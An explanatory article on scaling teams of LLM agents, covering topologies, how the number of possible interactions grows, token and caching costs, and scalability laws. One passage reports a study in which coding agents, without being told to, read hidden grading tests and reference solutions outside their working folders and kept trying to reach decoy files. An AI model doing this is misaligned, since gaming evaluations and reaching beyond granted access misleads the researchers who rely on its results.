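# Scaling teams of LLM agents: how interactions multiply and how orchestration limits the cost

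## What is a team of LLM agents, and what does it mean to scale one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. It reads its situation, picks an action such as a web search or an edit to a file, receives the result, and repeats until it finishes the task. A multi-agent system, or team, is two or more agents working on one task. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024), by Guo, Chen and colleagues, lists developing software, controlling several robots and simulating whole societies among the uses of such teams. Dividing the work adds overhead, because the agents may then have to inform, wait for and correct one another, and this overhead changes with the size of the team.

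### One agent and its limits

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model coupled with a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, carries out its actions and keeps track of the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes how an agent works as a loop. At each step, the model reads a history *h*, which contains the task and every action and result so far, and chooses an action *α*. The environment returns an observation *o*, and the harness appends the action and observation to the history, which becomes *h* + (*α*, *o*). One pass through this loop is a turn. For example, if an agent searches some code for the word "pandas" and gets back "Found 5 files", the model sees both the search and its result, along with everything earlier, when it chooses the next action.

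The history keeps growing, and its length affects both cost and quality. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel, but an agent that opens web pages and log files can fill it quickly. Once the history outgrows the window, the harness has to cut part of it.

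*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for building teams: a single agent is constrained by its context window, has only one perspective on its work, and does one thing at a time.

More room for context does not always help. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on longer and longer histories by replacing each attempt to stop with an instruction to continue. Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, while some fluctuated or got worse from the start. Agents lost answers they had got right with a shorter history, because the accumulated text interfered with their earlier reasoning. Some of that decline may come from making agents continue after they had finished, so the experiment probably overstates the harm in ordinary use. It still gives a reason to split the reading across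 several context windows. *Mozi* (2026), a drug discovery system, does this by giving each worker agent its own instructions and an isolated context window, so that one worker's reading does not fill up another's window.

Working in sequence costs time, and how much of that time a team can win back depends on the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, then *n* agents can speed the whole job up by at most

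1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If one agent needs an hour for a job, and 45 minutes of that work can run in parallel, three agents could finish it in 30 minutes, but no number of agents could finish it in less than 15. The researchers assigned the parts in advance, which removed most of the coordination, and found that Amdahl's law did limit the speedup. Highly parallel tasks sped up most, tasks with mixed dependencies less, and tasks in which each step depended on the previous one hardly at all.

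A second agent can provide the perspective that a single agent lacks, but a copy of the same model is a weak check. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) measure this weakness by the correlation *ρ* between two agents' errors, where 0 means that they err independently and values near 1 mean that they nearly always succeed or fail together. Suppose two agents each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. If *ρ* = 0.5, both are wrong 12% of the time. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake.

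### The parts of a team

Kim and colleagues define an agent system as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω). *A* is the set of agents. A system with one agent is a single-agent system, and a system with more is a team. *E* is the environment the agents act in, such as a folder of files, the web, a company database or a game. *C* is the topology, the pattern of links that determines which agents may send messages to which others.

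Ω is the orchestration policy. As Kim and colleagues define it, it determines how to combine the agents' outputs, whether a central agent may overrule the others, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. Orchestration usually also includes splitting the task and assigning the parts. Either fixed rules in ordinary code or an agent can do this. An agent that does it is called the orchestrator, and the agents that carry out the parts are called workers. In 2024, Guo and colleagues described orchestration as a pivotal challenge that grows with the number of agents.

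An agent that criticises and revises its own work is still a single agent, however many tools it uses, because all the reasoning runs through one loop. Agents count as a team if their outputs go into one answer, even if they never communicate, but *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a multi-agent system is made up of *interacting* agents.

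### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements, chosen to differ in whether there is an orchestrator and whether the workers can talk to each other. The journal version of their study is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). A small invented task illustrates the differences. A user asks which of three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, grew its revenue fastest last year. Each company has published a long annual report. Cedar moved the end of its financial year, so its latest report covers fifteen months, which makes its growth look better than it was.

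A **single agent** reads the three reports one after another. Everything it reads goes into one history, so it has a fair chance of noticing that Cedar's period is longer than the other two. But it is slow, and if the reports are long enough, Alder's may have dropped out of the context window by the time the agent reaches Cedar's.

In the **independent** arrangement, three agents read one report each, at the same time, and send their findings to a merging step. No agent sees another's work. The merging step that Kim and colleagues used joins the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so Cedar's inflated figure would go straight into the answer, and any gain over a single agent would have to come from parallel work alone.

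A **centralized** team has an orchestrator that gives each worker a report and collects the results. All messages pass through the orchestrator, so the links form a star topology. The orchestrator receives two figures that cover twelve months and one, Cedar's, that covers fifteen, and it can ask Cedar's worker for a comparable figure. This takes a second round and depends on the orchestrator spotting the discrepancy, since each worker has seen only one report.

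**Decentralized** agents have no orchestrator. Each can message every other agent (a full mesh), and they debate in rounds until they agree. After reading its own report, each agent shares its findings, reads the others', and revises. Alder's agent might ask why Cedar's costs cover five quarters, and Cedar's agent would then correct its figure. All three agents have a chance to catch the error, but each has to read the whole discussion.

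The **hybrid** arrangement keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers. Birch's worker and Cedar's worker could agree on what counts as revenue, so the orchestrator would receive two figures calculated the same way.

The table defines the five more formally, following Kim and colleagues. *n* is the number of agents (counting only the workers if there is an orchestrator), *k* is the maximum number of steps an agent may take in a round, *r* is the number of orchestrator rounds, and *d* is the number of debate rounds.

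| Arrangement | Permitted messages | Source of the final answer | Model calls grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | The agent | *k* |
| Independent | Each agent to the merging step | Joined outputs | *nk*, plus the merge |
| Centralized | Between orchestrator and each worker | Orchestrator | *rnk*, plus *r* for the orchestrator |
| Decentralized | Between every pair of agents | Consensus | *dnk*, plus a final step |
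| Hybrid | As centralized, plus some between workers | Orchestrator | As centralized, plus the exchanges between workers |

A single agent that takes ten steps makes about 10 calls to the model. An independent team of three such agents makes about 31, and a centralized or decentralized team of three working over two rounds makes a little over 60. A team that beats a single agent may therefore do so because it used more computing. To match the budgets, Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps and the single agent more.

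The annual reports suit a team because three agents can read them separately. Other tasks can't be usefully divided. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, agents make objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

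Real systems do not always fit one of the five. Guo and colleagues describe a shared message pool, where agents post messages and each agent takes the ones relevant to its role. In the teams that Sander and colleagues tested, agents work mostly in sequence, and each leaves a short summary in a common chat for the next. Larger systems often use a tree, which is a topology with several levels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a tree in which a top-level orchestrator delegates to managers for particular domains, which delegate to workers. Each agent needs information about only the agent above it and those directly below.

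### Horizontal and vertical scaling

Scaling a team horizontally means adding agents, while scaling it vertically means making each agent more capable, with a stronger model, more reasoning, a longer context or better tools. The terms come from computing, where they refer to machines and copies of software. *ElasticMoE* (2025), a paper on running language models for many users, uses "horizontal" for adding or removing whole copies of a model service and "vertical" for changing the resources of one copy.

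The term "horizontal scaling" has been applied to teams of LLM agents since at least January 2025, when a survey by Tran and colleagues used it for multiple agents working together towards collective intelligence. Other papers use different terms for much the same distinction between adding agents and strengthening existing ones. Liu and colleagues write of "scaling out" and "scaling up", and note that both draw on the same budget, so computing used for a new agent is not available to strengthen an existing one. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) uses "width" and "depth". *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025) uses "vertical scaling" more narrowly, for letting one model reason at greater length.

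"Vertical" and "horizontal" also have a second sense, which causes more trouble. *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures* (Masterman, Sawtell and colleagues, 2024) calls an architecture "vertical" when a lead agent has others reporting to it, and "horizontal" when the agents discuss as equals. *Enhancing Investment Analysis* (2024) uses the terms the same way for its groups of financial agents. Some authors therefore describe adding layers of management to a team as vertical scaling. "Hierarchy" is a clearer word for that, and it leaves "vertical" free for strengthening the individual agent. In terms of cost, a team of twelve workers that gains three middle managers has scaled horizontally, because it now has three more agents to run.

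The two directions don't cover every way to spend more on a team. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, distinguish four kinds of scaling. Their "structure scaling" includes adding agents, and their "capability scaling" and "resource scaling" (better models, more tools, more memory) come close to the vertical direction. "Interaction scaling", such as more rounds of debate among the same agents, fits neither direction but can still raise the team's bill.

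In 2023 *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* observed that most research used only a few agents, and that the designer could fix the number in advance or let the system adjust it as it ran. Teams now range from three agents to thousands in a few working systems. Sander and colleagues tested teams of three, five and seven agents, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) covers 8 to 256, and *SPD-RAG* (2026) reports 590 for a system named MegaAgent.

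At any of these sizes, deciding whether to grow means comparing two teams that differ by one agent. Xian and colleagues point out that this comparison requires only the extra agent's marginal impact, which includes both what it adds and the burden it places on the others. The number of agents can be a misleading measure of what they add, because some may only repeat what the rest have already found. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence.

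A fourth agent on the annual-report task would have no report of its own to read. It could check the three figures the other agents found, which would be useful if it made different errors from theirs. In a centralized team, the orchestrator would then have one more set of findings to read, while in a full mesh, each of the three original agents would have one more set to read in every round.

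## How fast does the number of possible interactions grow?

In a full mesh, adding a fourth agent to the annual-report task would raise the number of pairs that can exchange messages from three to six. How fast the possibilities grow depends on whether one counts pairs of agents, groups of any size, the orders in which agents can act, or the combinations of actions they can take. The number of pairs grows quadratically, which is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of possible groups. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs but could form more than 10^30 different groups.

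### Pairs, groups, orders and joint actions

Each of *n* agents can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, once from each end, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Four agents form 6 pairs, ten form 45, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500. A newcomer to a team of *n* agents adds *n* pairs, one with each existing member. If direction matters, because one agent might be allowed to write to another but not the reverse, there are *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links, twice the number of pairs.

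These formulas apply to a full mesh. A star with one orchestrator and *n* workers has only *n* links. A tree has one link fewer than it has agents, because every agent except the top one has exactly one agent above it.

To count groups, go through the agents and decide for each one whether it is in or out. With two options per agent, there are 2ⁿ possible selections. One of them is empty and *n* contain a single agent, which leaves

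2ⁿ − *n* − 1

groups of two or more. Four agents can form six pairs, four trios and one group of four, or 11 groups altogether. Ten agents can form 1,013 and twenty can form 1,048,555. Each new agent roughly doubles the total, because every existing group can now exist with or without the newcomer.

If *n* agents each act once, any of them can go first, any of the remaining *n* − 1 can go second, and so on. Multiplying these choices gives *n*! possible orders, which is 24 for four agents and 3,628,800 for ten. Order matters when one agent's work depends on another's. For example, an agent can't check the revenue figures until the others have posted them. Giving each of four agents a second turn raises the number of possible orders from 24 to 2,520.

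Joint actions multiply in a similar way. If each agent has *a* choices at each step, a team of *n* agents has *a*ⁿ combinations per step. With three choices (keep working, message a colleague or stop), four agents have 81 combinations and ten have 59,049. Over five steps, the four agents have about 3.5 billion possible sequences. The number of choices can also grow with the team. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) formalizes a setting in which each of *n* agents picks one of the *n* to interact with in every round. This gives *n*ⁿ combinations per round, or 256 for four agents and ten billion for ten.

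| Agents | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Orders, one turn each | Joint actions, three choices each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 24 | 81 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 3,628,800 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 4.0 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷⁷ |

The number of pairs grows quadratically, so doubling the team roughly quadruples it. The numbers of groups and joint actions grow exponentially, so each added agent multiplies each count by a roughly constant factor. Adding one agent to a team of a hundred raises the number of pairs by 2% but doubles the number of groups and triples the number of joint actions in the table. The number of orders grows faster still, because the multiplier itself rises with each agent. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, drew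 the same distinction in *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*. He described Moore's law on computer chips as "exponential in time" and his own law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its size, as "quadratic in size".

### Which claims need which count

To estimate how many tokens messages use, it is enough to count pairs of agents. If every agent writes to every other once per round, a team of ten makes 90 deliveries per round and a team of a hundred makes 9,900. Each delivery uses tokens because an agent has to read it. This quadratic growth makes large full meshes expensive, but a computer system can still handle 9,900 deliveries. Token use would grow exponentially only through some further mechanism, such as a separate discussion in every possible group.

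The larger counts matter when someone wants to know everything a team might do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a team of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. One failure they describe is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Testing agents one at a time can't reveal this, and testing them in pairs may miss it, since an agent might keep its answer when one other agent disagrees but give way to two. Ruling out such effects by exhaustive testing would mean covering every group, order and joint action. Testing every joint action of twenty agents with three choices each in a single step would take about 110 years at one test per second.

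Even that would not be conclusive, because the same team can behave differently when run again. Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged 1,902 runs of coding-agent teams in *When Agents Coordinate*. For one task, they collected data on the same configuration twice, with the same model and identical prompts, and got two incompatible growth rates. In practice, testers have to sample. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and then gradually increasing the team's exposure to situations where it could do harm. Sampling can find failures and estimate how often they occur, but it can't show that a rare combination is harmless.

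### Managers, programmers and networks

The idea that the number of relationships in a group grows faster than the number of people is much older than LLM agents. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant based in Paris, used it in a 1933 paper to explain why a manager should have few direct subordinates. *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011) traces the paper to the bulletin of the International Management Institute, and *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick and Urwick, 1937) reprinted it.

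Graicunas argued that managers underestimate their load because they count only their one-on-one dealings with subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he can also speak to Dick with Harry present, or to Harry with Dick present, and people behave differently in front of others. He also has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. Together with Tom's two one-on-one relationships, that makes six.

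For *n* subordinates, Graicunas counted *n* direct relationships and *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, one in each direction. He then added *n*(2ⁿ/2 − 1) group relationships, because the manager can address any one subordinate in the presence of any selection of the others. The total is

*n*(2ⁿ/2 + *n* − 1).

Four subordinates give 4 + 12 + 28 = 44 relationships, five give 100 and six give 222. Graicunas described the step from four to five as a 127 per cent increase in complexity in return for 20 per cent more working capacity. (Going from four subordinates to five is an increase of 25 per cent. His figure is right only if the manager counts as part of the capacity.)

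These totals depend heavily on the counting rules. Graicunas also gave a minimum version, which counts each pair and each group once. Its totals for four, five and six subordinates are 21, 41 and 78. Both versions grow exponentially only because they include groups; the cross relationships alone grow quadratically. He preferred the larger totals because he had no way to weigh one kind of relationship against another. Dick's opinion of Harry therefore counts as much as Tom's instructions to Dick.

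His recommended limit of four or five subordinates also depends on his assumption that a manager can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the formula's values for four subordinates. The formula shows how quickly the possible relationships multiply, but someone has to measure how many of them a manager, or an orchestrator, can handle.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, applied the count of pairs to programming in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He divided the communication burden into training and intercommunication. Training grows linearly with the number of workers, because each new worker has to learn the goals and the plan. Intercommunication grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2 if each part of the work has to be coordinated separately with every other part, and faster if three or four people have to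 meet to settle something.

Brooks's best-known conclusion is Brooks's law, that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called it an outrageous oversimplification and supported it with an example. Three people have four months for a job estimated at twelve person-months, but the first month's work takes them two. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people doing the work. At least seven person-months of work then remain for five people to do in one month. The manager also has to redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing.

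The delay in this example comes from training and from redividing the work, not from the number of pairs, so it could occur even if team members rarely spoke. Training should take less time for LLM agents, since an agent can read its briefing in minutes. Redividing a half-finished task is still a problem, because an agent that joins late may have to take over part of what another has already begun.

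In *That Sneaky Exponential*, the computer scientist David Reed (1999) argued that the value of a network that lets its members form groups grows like 2ⁿ, because *n* members can form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups. This became known as Reed's law. Reed was valuing potential connections, which can be worth paying for even if nobody uses them. His example was a phone that can call only the emergency number, which people buy hoping never to need it.

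Reed also wrote the total value of a network as *aN* + *bN*² + *c*2ᴺ, and pointed out that the exponential term eventually outgrows the others however small *c* is. That term counts every possible group, but only groups that meet send messages and use tokens, so group interactions need not overwhelm a large team of agents. Reed noted that people's money and attention grow only in proportion to their number, so a large network can't make use of most of its potential groups.

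### What the task demands

The formula for pairs gives the maximum number of pairs that can be in contact, but it does not limit the number of messages, because one pair can exchange many. In one of Destefanis and Aste's experiments, teams of eight, which have 28 pairs, sent about 88 messages per run. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), which applies Brooks's argument to LLM agents, also distinguishes the number of potential relationships from the number of communication events.

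Limiting the links between agents also doesn't guarantee lower token use. Wu and colleagues built a team around a central coordinator and compared it with MetaGPT, an earlier framework that gives agents roles such as architect and engineer. Their team made an average of 10 model calls, compared with 15 for MetaGPT, but used four times as many tokens, partly because each of its calls could produce more output. It also completed more of the work.

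The number of links a team needs depends on how interdependent the parts of its task are. Brooks stated this condition explicitly in his formula, and he noted that workers picking cotton need no communication at all. Graicunas made a similar exception for subordinates whose work is unconnected. His example was a British general in the First World War who had six direct subordinates. Three of them commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another, so the general had well under the 222 relationships given by the formula to manage.

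Destefanis and Aste tested LLM agents on tasks with two kinds of dependency. In the "distributed" task, they divided the specification of one program function into four parts (its inputs and outputs, the rules for a valid order, the discounts and the sorting) and shared these among the agents without telling them who held which part. In the "chained" task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a processing chain and knew of only the step before its own. Nearly every agent messaged nearly every other in the distributed task, whatever the size of the team, while the chained task produced sparse networks in which the gap between actual and possible links widened as the team grew.

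Using more agents than the task had parts led to extra messages. When eight agents shared the four parts of the distributed task, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages. They averaged 13.7 each, against 8.4 for the agents with a part, because they had to ask the others for everything. A fourth agent on the annual-report task could end up in the same position.

A chain needs few links, but they must be the right ones. Destefanis and Aste also gave eight agents one step each of an invoice calculation, and all ten runs failed because the agents never agreed whether to round the amount at every step or only at the end. The choice affected two neighbouring agents, but neither was responsible for making it. More links would probably not have helped, since the teams already discussed rounding in every run.

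Dependencies between tasks also reduce the larger counts. Four agents can do independent tasks in any of 24 orders and get the same result, but if the tasks form a strict chain, only one order works. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* found that agents broke such orders when they chose their own tasks. Some started a step before a teammate had finished the step it depended on, and others edited the same file at the same time, so one agent overwrote another's work.

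The number of joint actions can be reduced in a similar way. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, describe how researchers do this in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to act as a team. Methods that choose every agent's action centrally face all *a*ⁿ combinations. A coordination graph records which agents' actions affect each other, often only a few teammates for each agent, so that a method can evaluate just those local combinations. For ten agents in a chain with three choices each, that means nine links with nine combinations each, or 81 values instead of 59,049. But if two agents affect each other and the graph has no link between them, the method overlooks their joint effect.

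### Do unused links matter?

Destefanis and Aste provide good evidence that real teams use few of the links available to them, so the large counts may be beside the point. Direct messages in their teams at first grew close to quadratically, as the formula for pairs would suggest, but much of the growth came from a single early round in which the agents introduced themselves. Much less direct messaging continued afterwards. In their largest teams, sixteen agents on a sixteen-step chain, the average agent exchanged named messages with 0.28 others out of a possible 15, which means about two pairs out of 120 were in contact.

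The figure of 0.28 understates how much contact there was, because it covers only messages addressed to a particular agent, and the larger teams had shifted towards broadcasts, which go to everyone. A sixteen-step chain has 15 boundaries where neighbours must agree. Two pairs in contact could hardly have settled them all, so much of the coordination presumably went through broadcasts and shared files. Still, the objection is right about estimating costs. The messages a team sends, and which agents read them, are a better guide to what it will spend than *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is a worst case.

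An unused link matters for safety and reliability as long as nothing prevents an agent from using it. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974), a paper about an early operating system that many people shared, proposed giving every program and user only the privileges necessary for the job, to minimize the number of *potential* interactions. Accidents then do less damage, and if someone suspects misuse, there are fewer programs to audit. In a full mesh of 16 agents, a wrong figure from one could go directly to any of the other 15, whereas a chain enforced by the software would limit it to two direct recipients at most, although they might pass it on.

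Destefanis and Aste came across an unplanned example of a link that would have been missing from a list of those the task required. They graded each program with a hidden set of tests stored outside the agents' working folders. No prompt told the agents to look for the tests, but nothing blocked access to them, and the researchers later found that agents had been reading both the tests and the reference solution. When they repeated the key conditions with decoys in place of the hidden files, agents still tried to access them in four fifths of 244 runs.

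The incident also weakens the evidence that teams use few links, since agents that can read the solution have less need to ask their teammates. The repeat runs confirmed the findings on coordinators and shared files but did not retest the shape of the networks.

To reduce the number of possible interactions, the software that carries the messages has to refuse those that the topology does not allow. An instruction in a prompt is not enough. Naming one agent as coordinator in its prompt did not turn Destefanis and Aste's teams into star networks, because every agent could still message every other and continued to do so. Saltzer recommended starting with no access and granting permissions one at a time, because a forgotten permission soon shows up as a refused request, while one that someone forgets to remove may go unnoticed.

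Refusing messages creates extra work when the designer has misjudged which steps depend on each other. In one version of the chained task, the correct order of the output depended on a constant that appeared only in the instructions for a step elsewhere in the chain. Agents that could message anyone could ask for it directly. If the software had allowed messages only between neighbours, the agents in between would have had to pass the constant along, even though they didn't need it for their own steps.

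## How do interactions turn into tokens, delay and errors?

An agent writes a message once, but every recipient has to read it, and providers charge for both the writing and the reading. In a large full mesh, reading accounts for nearly all the tokens. Interactions also add delay because agents wait for one another. They allow errors that an agent working alone could not make, such as overwriting another agent's file.

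### Tokens written and tokens read

Suppose each of *n* agents in a full mesh writes *m* tokens in a round and sends them to all the others. The team writes *nm* tokens, but each message has *n* − 1 readers, so the team reads

*n*(*n* − 1)*m*.

Ten agents that each write 500 tokens, or about 375 words, produce 5,000 tokens in a round and read 45,000.

The gap widens over several rounds, because the model rereads an agent's whole history at every call. After the first round, each of the ten agents reads 4,500 tokens from the other nine. After the second it reads 9,000, because the first round's messages are still in its history, and after the fifth it reads 22,500. Over five rounds this comes to 67,500 tokens per agent and 675,000 for the team, which has written only 25,000. For *r* rounds, the total read is

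*n*(*n* − 1)*m* × *r*(*r* + 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds as well as the square of the number of agents. Ten rounds would bring the same team to almost 2.5 million tokens.

Even this estimate is low for agents that use tools. The formula assumes that each agent calls its model once per round and reads only what the others wrote. An agent that takes ten steps in a round sends the history to its model ten times, along with its own messages and tool results.

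If 100 agents each wrote 500 tokens per round and read all the others' messages, together they would write 50,000 tokens per round and read 4.95 million. Each agent would read 49,500 tokens per round, so by the fifth round the others' messages would total 247,500 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token context window.

The messages that agents send each other don't reach the user, so *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these "communication tokens" from the output tokens that make up the final answer. It treats communication tokens as an intermediate product, like parts that one department of a factory makes for another.

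Reading costs less per token than writing, so the gap in cost is smaller than the gap in token count. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, the ten agents would spend $2.70 on reading and $0.50 on writing over their five rounds. Reading would cost about five times as much as writing, although the agents read 27 times as many tokens as they write.

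### What caching saves

Agents reread much of that text, and prompt caching makes rereading cheaper. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for reused text on most of its models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. Storing text for reuse costs 25% more than the normal input price.

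In the example, 225,000 of the 675,000 tokens are new to the agent reading them, and the other 450,000 are repeats. On Opus 5.5, the new tokens would cost about $1.13, including the storage charge, and the repeats $0.09. Caching would therefore cut the cost of reading from $2.70 to about $1.22. It removes most of the penalty for extra rounds, but each agent still has to read every new message once, and that cost grows with *n*(*n* − 1).

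Agents receive much the same messages, but they can share a cache only if the shared text comes at the start of each request. Many teams instead start each agent's prompt with instructions for its role. Even if the designer moves those instructions to the end, the cached text becomes available only once the first response has started, so ten agents that begin a round at the same moment would each process the messages from scratch. To avoid this, one agent has to start first while the others wait for its response to begin.

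Slow agents can make caching less useful. By default, Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes from the start of the last request that used it. If one agent takes six minutes to finish its part of a round, the caches of the agents waiting for it may expire. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, but writing to it costs twice the normal input price.

Caching also saves time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* reported that, on earlier models, caching a 100,000-token prompt cut the wait for the first token of the reply from 11.5 seconds to 2.4.

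Caching spares the provider from processing old messages again, but they still take up space in the context window. The hundred-agent team would run out of room in the fifth round even with a cache, and a long history can still interfere with an agent's reasoning.

The harness has to delete or summarize old messages to make room. The next request then no longer matches the text the provider has stored, so everything after the change is charged at full price again. A team that trims its history often therefore benefits less from caching.

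### Why more agents bring less speed

A team can also lose time to work that only one agent can do at a time. Amdahl's law comes from adding up the time each part of a job takes.

Suppose one agent needs 1 unit of time for the whole job. If *n* agents share the parallel fraction *p* equally, that part takes *p*/*n*, while the sequential part still takes 1 − *p*. The speedup is therefore 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*n*).

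If 90 percent of the work can be done in parallel, five agents need 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28 of the original time, so they are about 3.6 times as fast as one. Ten agents are 5.3 times as fast, and no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth of the work still takes the same time. In the annual-report task, the sequential part includes assigning the reports at the start and comparing the growth figures at the end.

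Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but a user with more agents may give them more to do. In *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, Holtman and Gunther (2008) describe John Gustafson's variant, in which the parallel work grows with the number of processors. If a tenth of the time still goes to sequential work, five agents get through 4.6 times as much as one. A team asked to compare thirty companies instead of three might therefore use its extra agents better than Amdahl's law suggests. Holtman and Gunther add that computer systems have rarely come close to linear speedup.

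Neither formula allows for the possibility that an extra agent slows the team down. Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law does. As Gunther, Subramanyam and Parvu (2011) give it in *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores*, the output of *N* processors relative to one is

*N* / (1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1)).

The coefficient *a* measures contention, the time processors spend queueing for something that only one can use at a time. The coefficient *b* measures the overhead of keeping the processors' copies of the data consistent. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs to keep consistent, and the last term is proportional to that number, with the factor of 2 absorbed into *b*. If *b* is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with *a* as the sequential fraction.

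The pairwise term grows with the square of *N* and eventually outweighs the *N* on top. Output peaks at

*N* = √((1 − *a*)/*b*)

and falls after that. The table uses *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.01. These values are illustrative and do not come from measurements of LLM agents.

| Agents | Speed with *b* = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Speed with *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
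| 20 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 0.95 |

The team is fastest with about ten agents, at 4.3 times the speed of one. Twenty agents are only 3.5 times as fast as one, and a hundred are slightly slower than one. Reducing the pairwise overhead *b* raises the best team size, but only by the square root of the reduction. Cutting *b* to a quarter doubles the best size to about twenty agents, which work at 6.9 times the speed of one.

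Falling output is common in ordinary computing. Gunther and colleagues tested three releases of memcached, a program that websites use to keep frequently requested data in memory. All three were fastest with six or seven parallel threads and slower with twelve. Even a tiny pairwise coefficient can matter. Holtman and Gunther fitted the law to a benchmark of business software and found *a* = 0.18 and *b* = 0.0005, which puts the peak at about 42 simultaneous users.

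Holtman and Gunther's classification of computing tasks suggests which agent teams would have a high *b*. Searching text in parallel and answering read-only queries have neither contention nor pairwise overhead, while tasks that change shared data have both. Three agents reading separate annual reports resemble the parallel search, and several agents editing the same program resemble the tasks that change shared data. Holtman and Gunther also compare falling output with Brooks's law, in which people take the place of processors.

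The formula is not a reliable source of exact team sizes. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derived the law from a model of a repairman tending a set of machines. The law describes the case where all the machines break down at once and the preparation for each repair grows with the length of the queue. It is therefore a lower bound on output, and a team whose agents report at different times may do better. To estimate *a* and *b*, Gunther and colleagues recommend measuring at least half a dozen sizes. LLM teams would need repeated runs at each size because their behaviour varies so much. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* tested Amdahl's law on agents but left the Universal Scalability Law for future work.

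The law also describes only how much a team produces, not whether the work is correct. Accuracy, too, can rise and then fall as a team grows. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams on multiple-choice questions while holding the length of the context fixed. On abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. The study attributes the fall to coordination overhead, but its design rules out only context length as another explanation. The evidence is also thin, since the percentages are consistent with a test of 51 questions, on which the fall from four agents to eight would be a difference of four answers.

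### Costs that are not messages

Counting messages misses some of the problems that arise when agents work together. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files, and the earlier changes disappeared without an error message. They also replaced files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks the researchers had assigned in advance.

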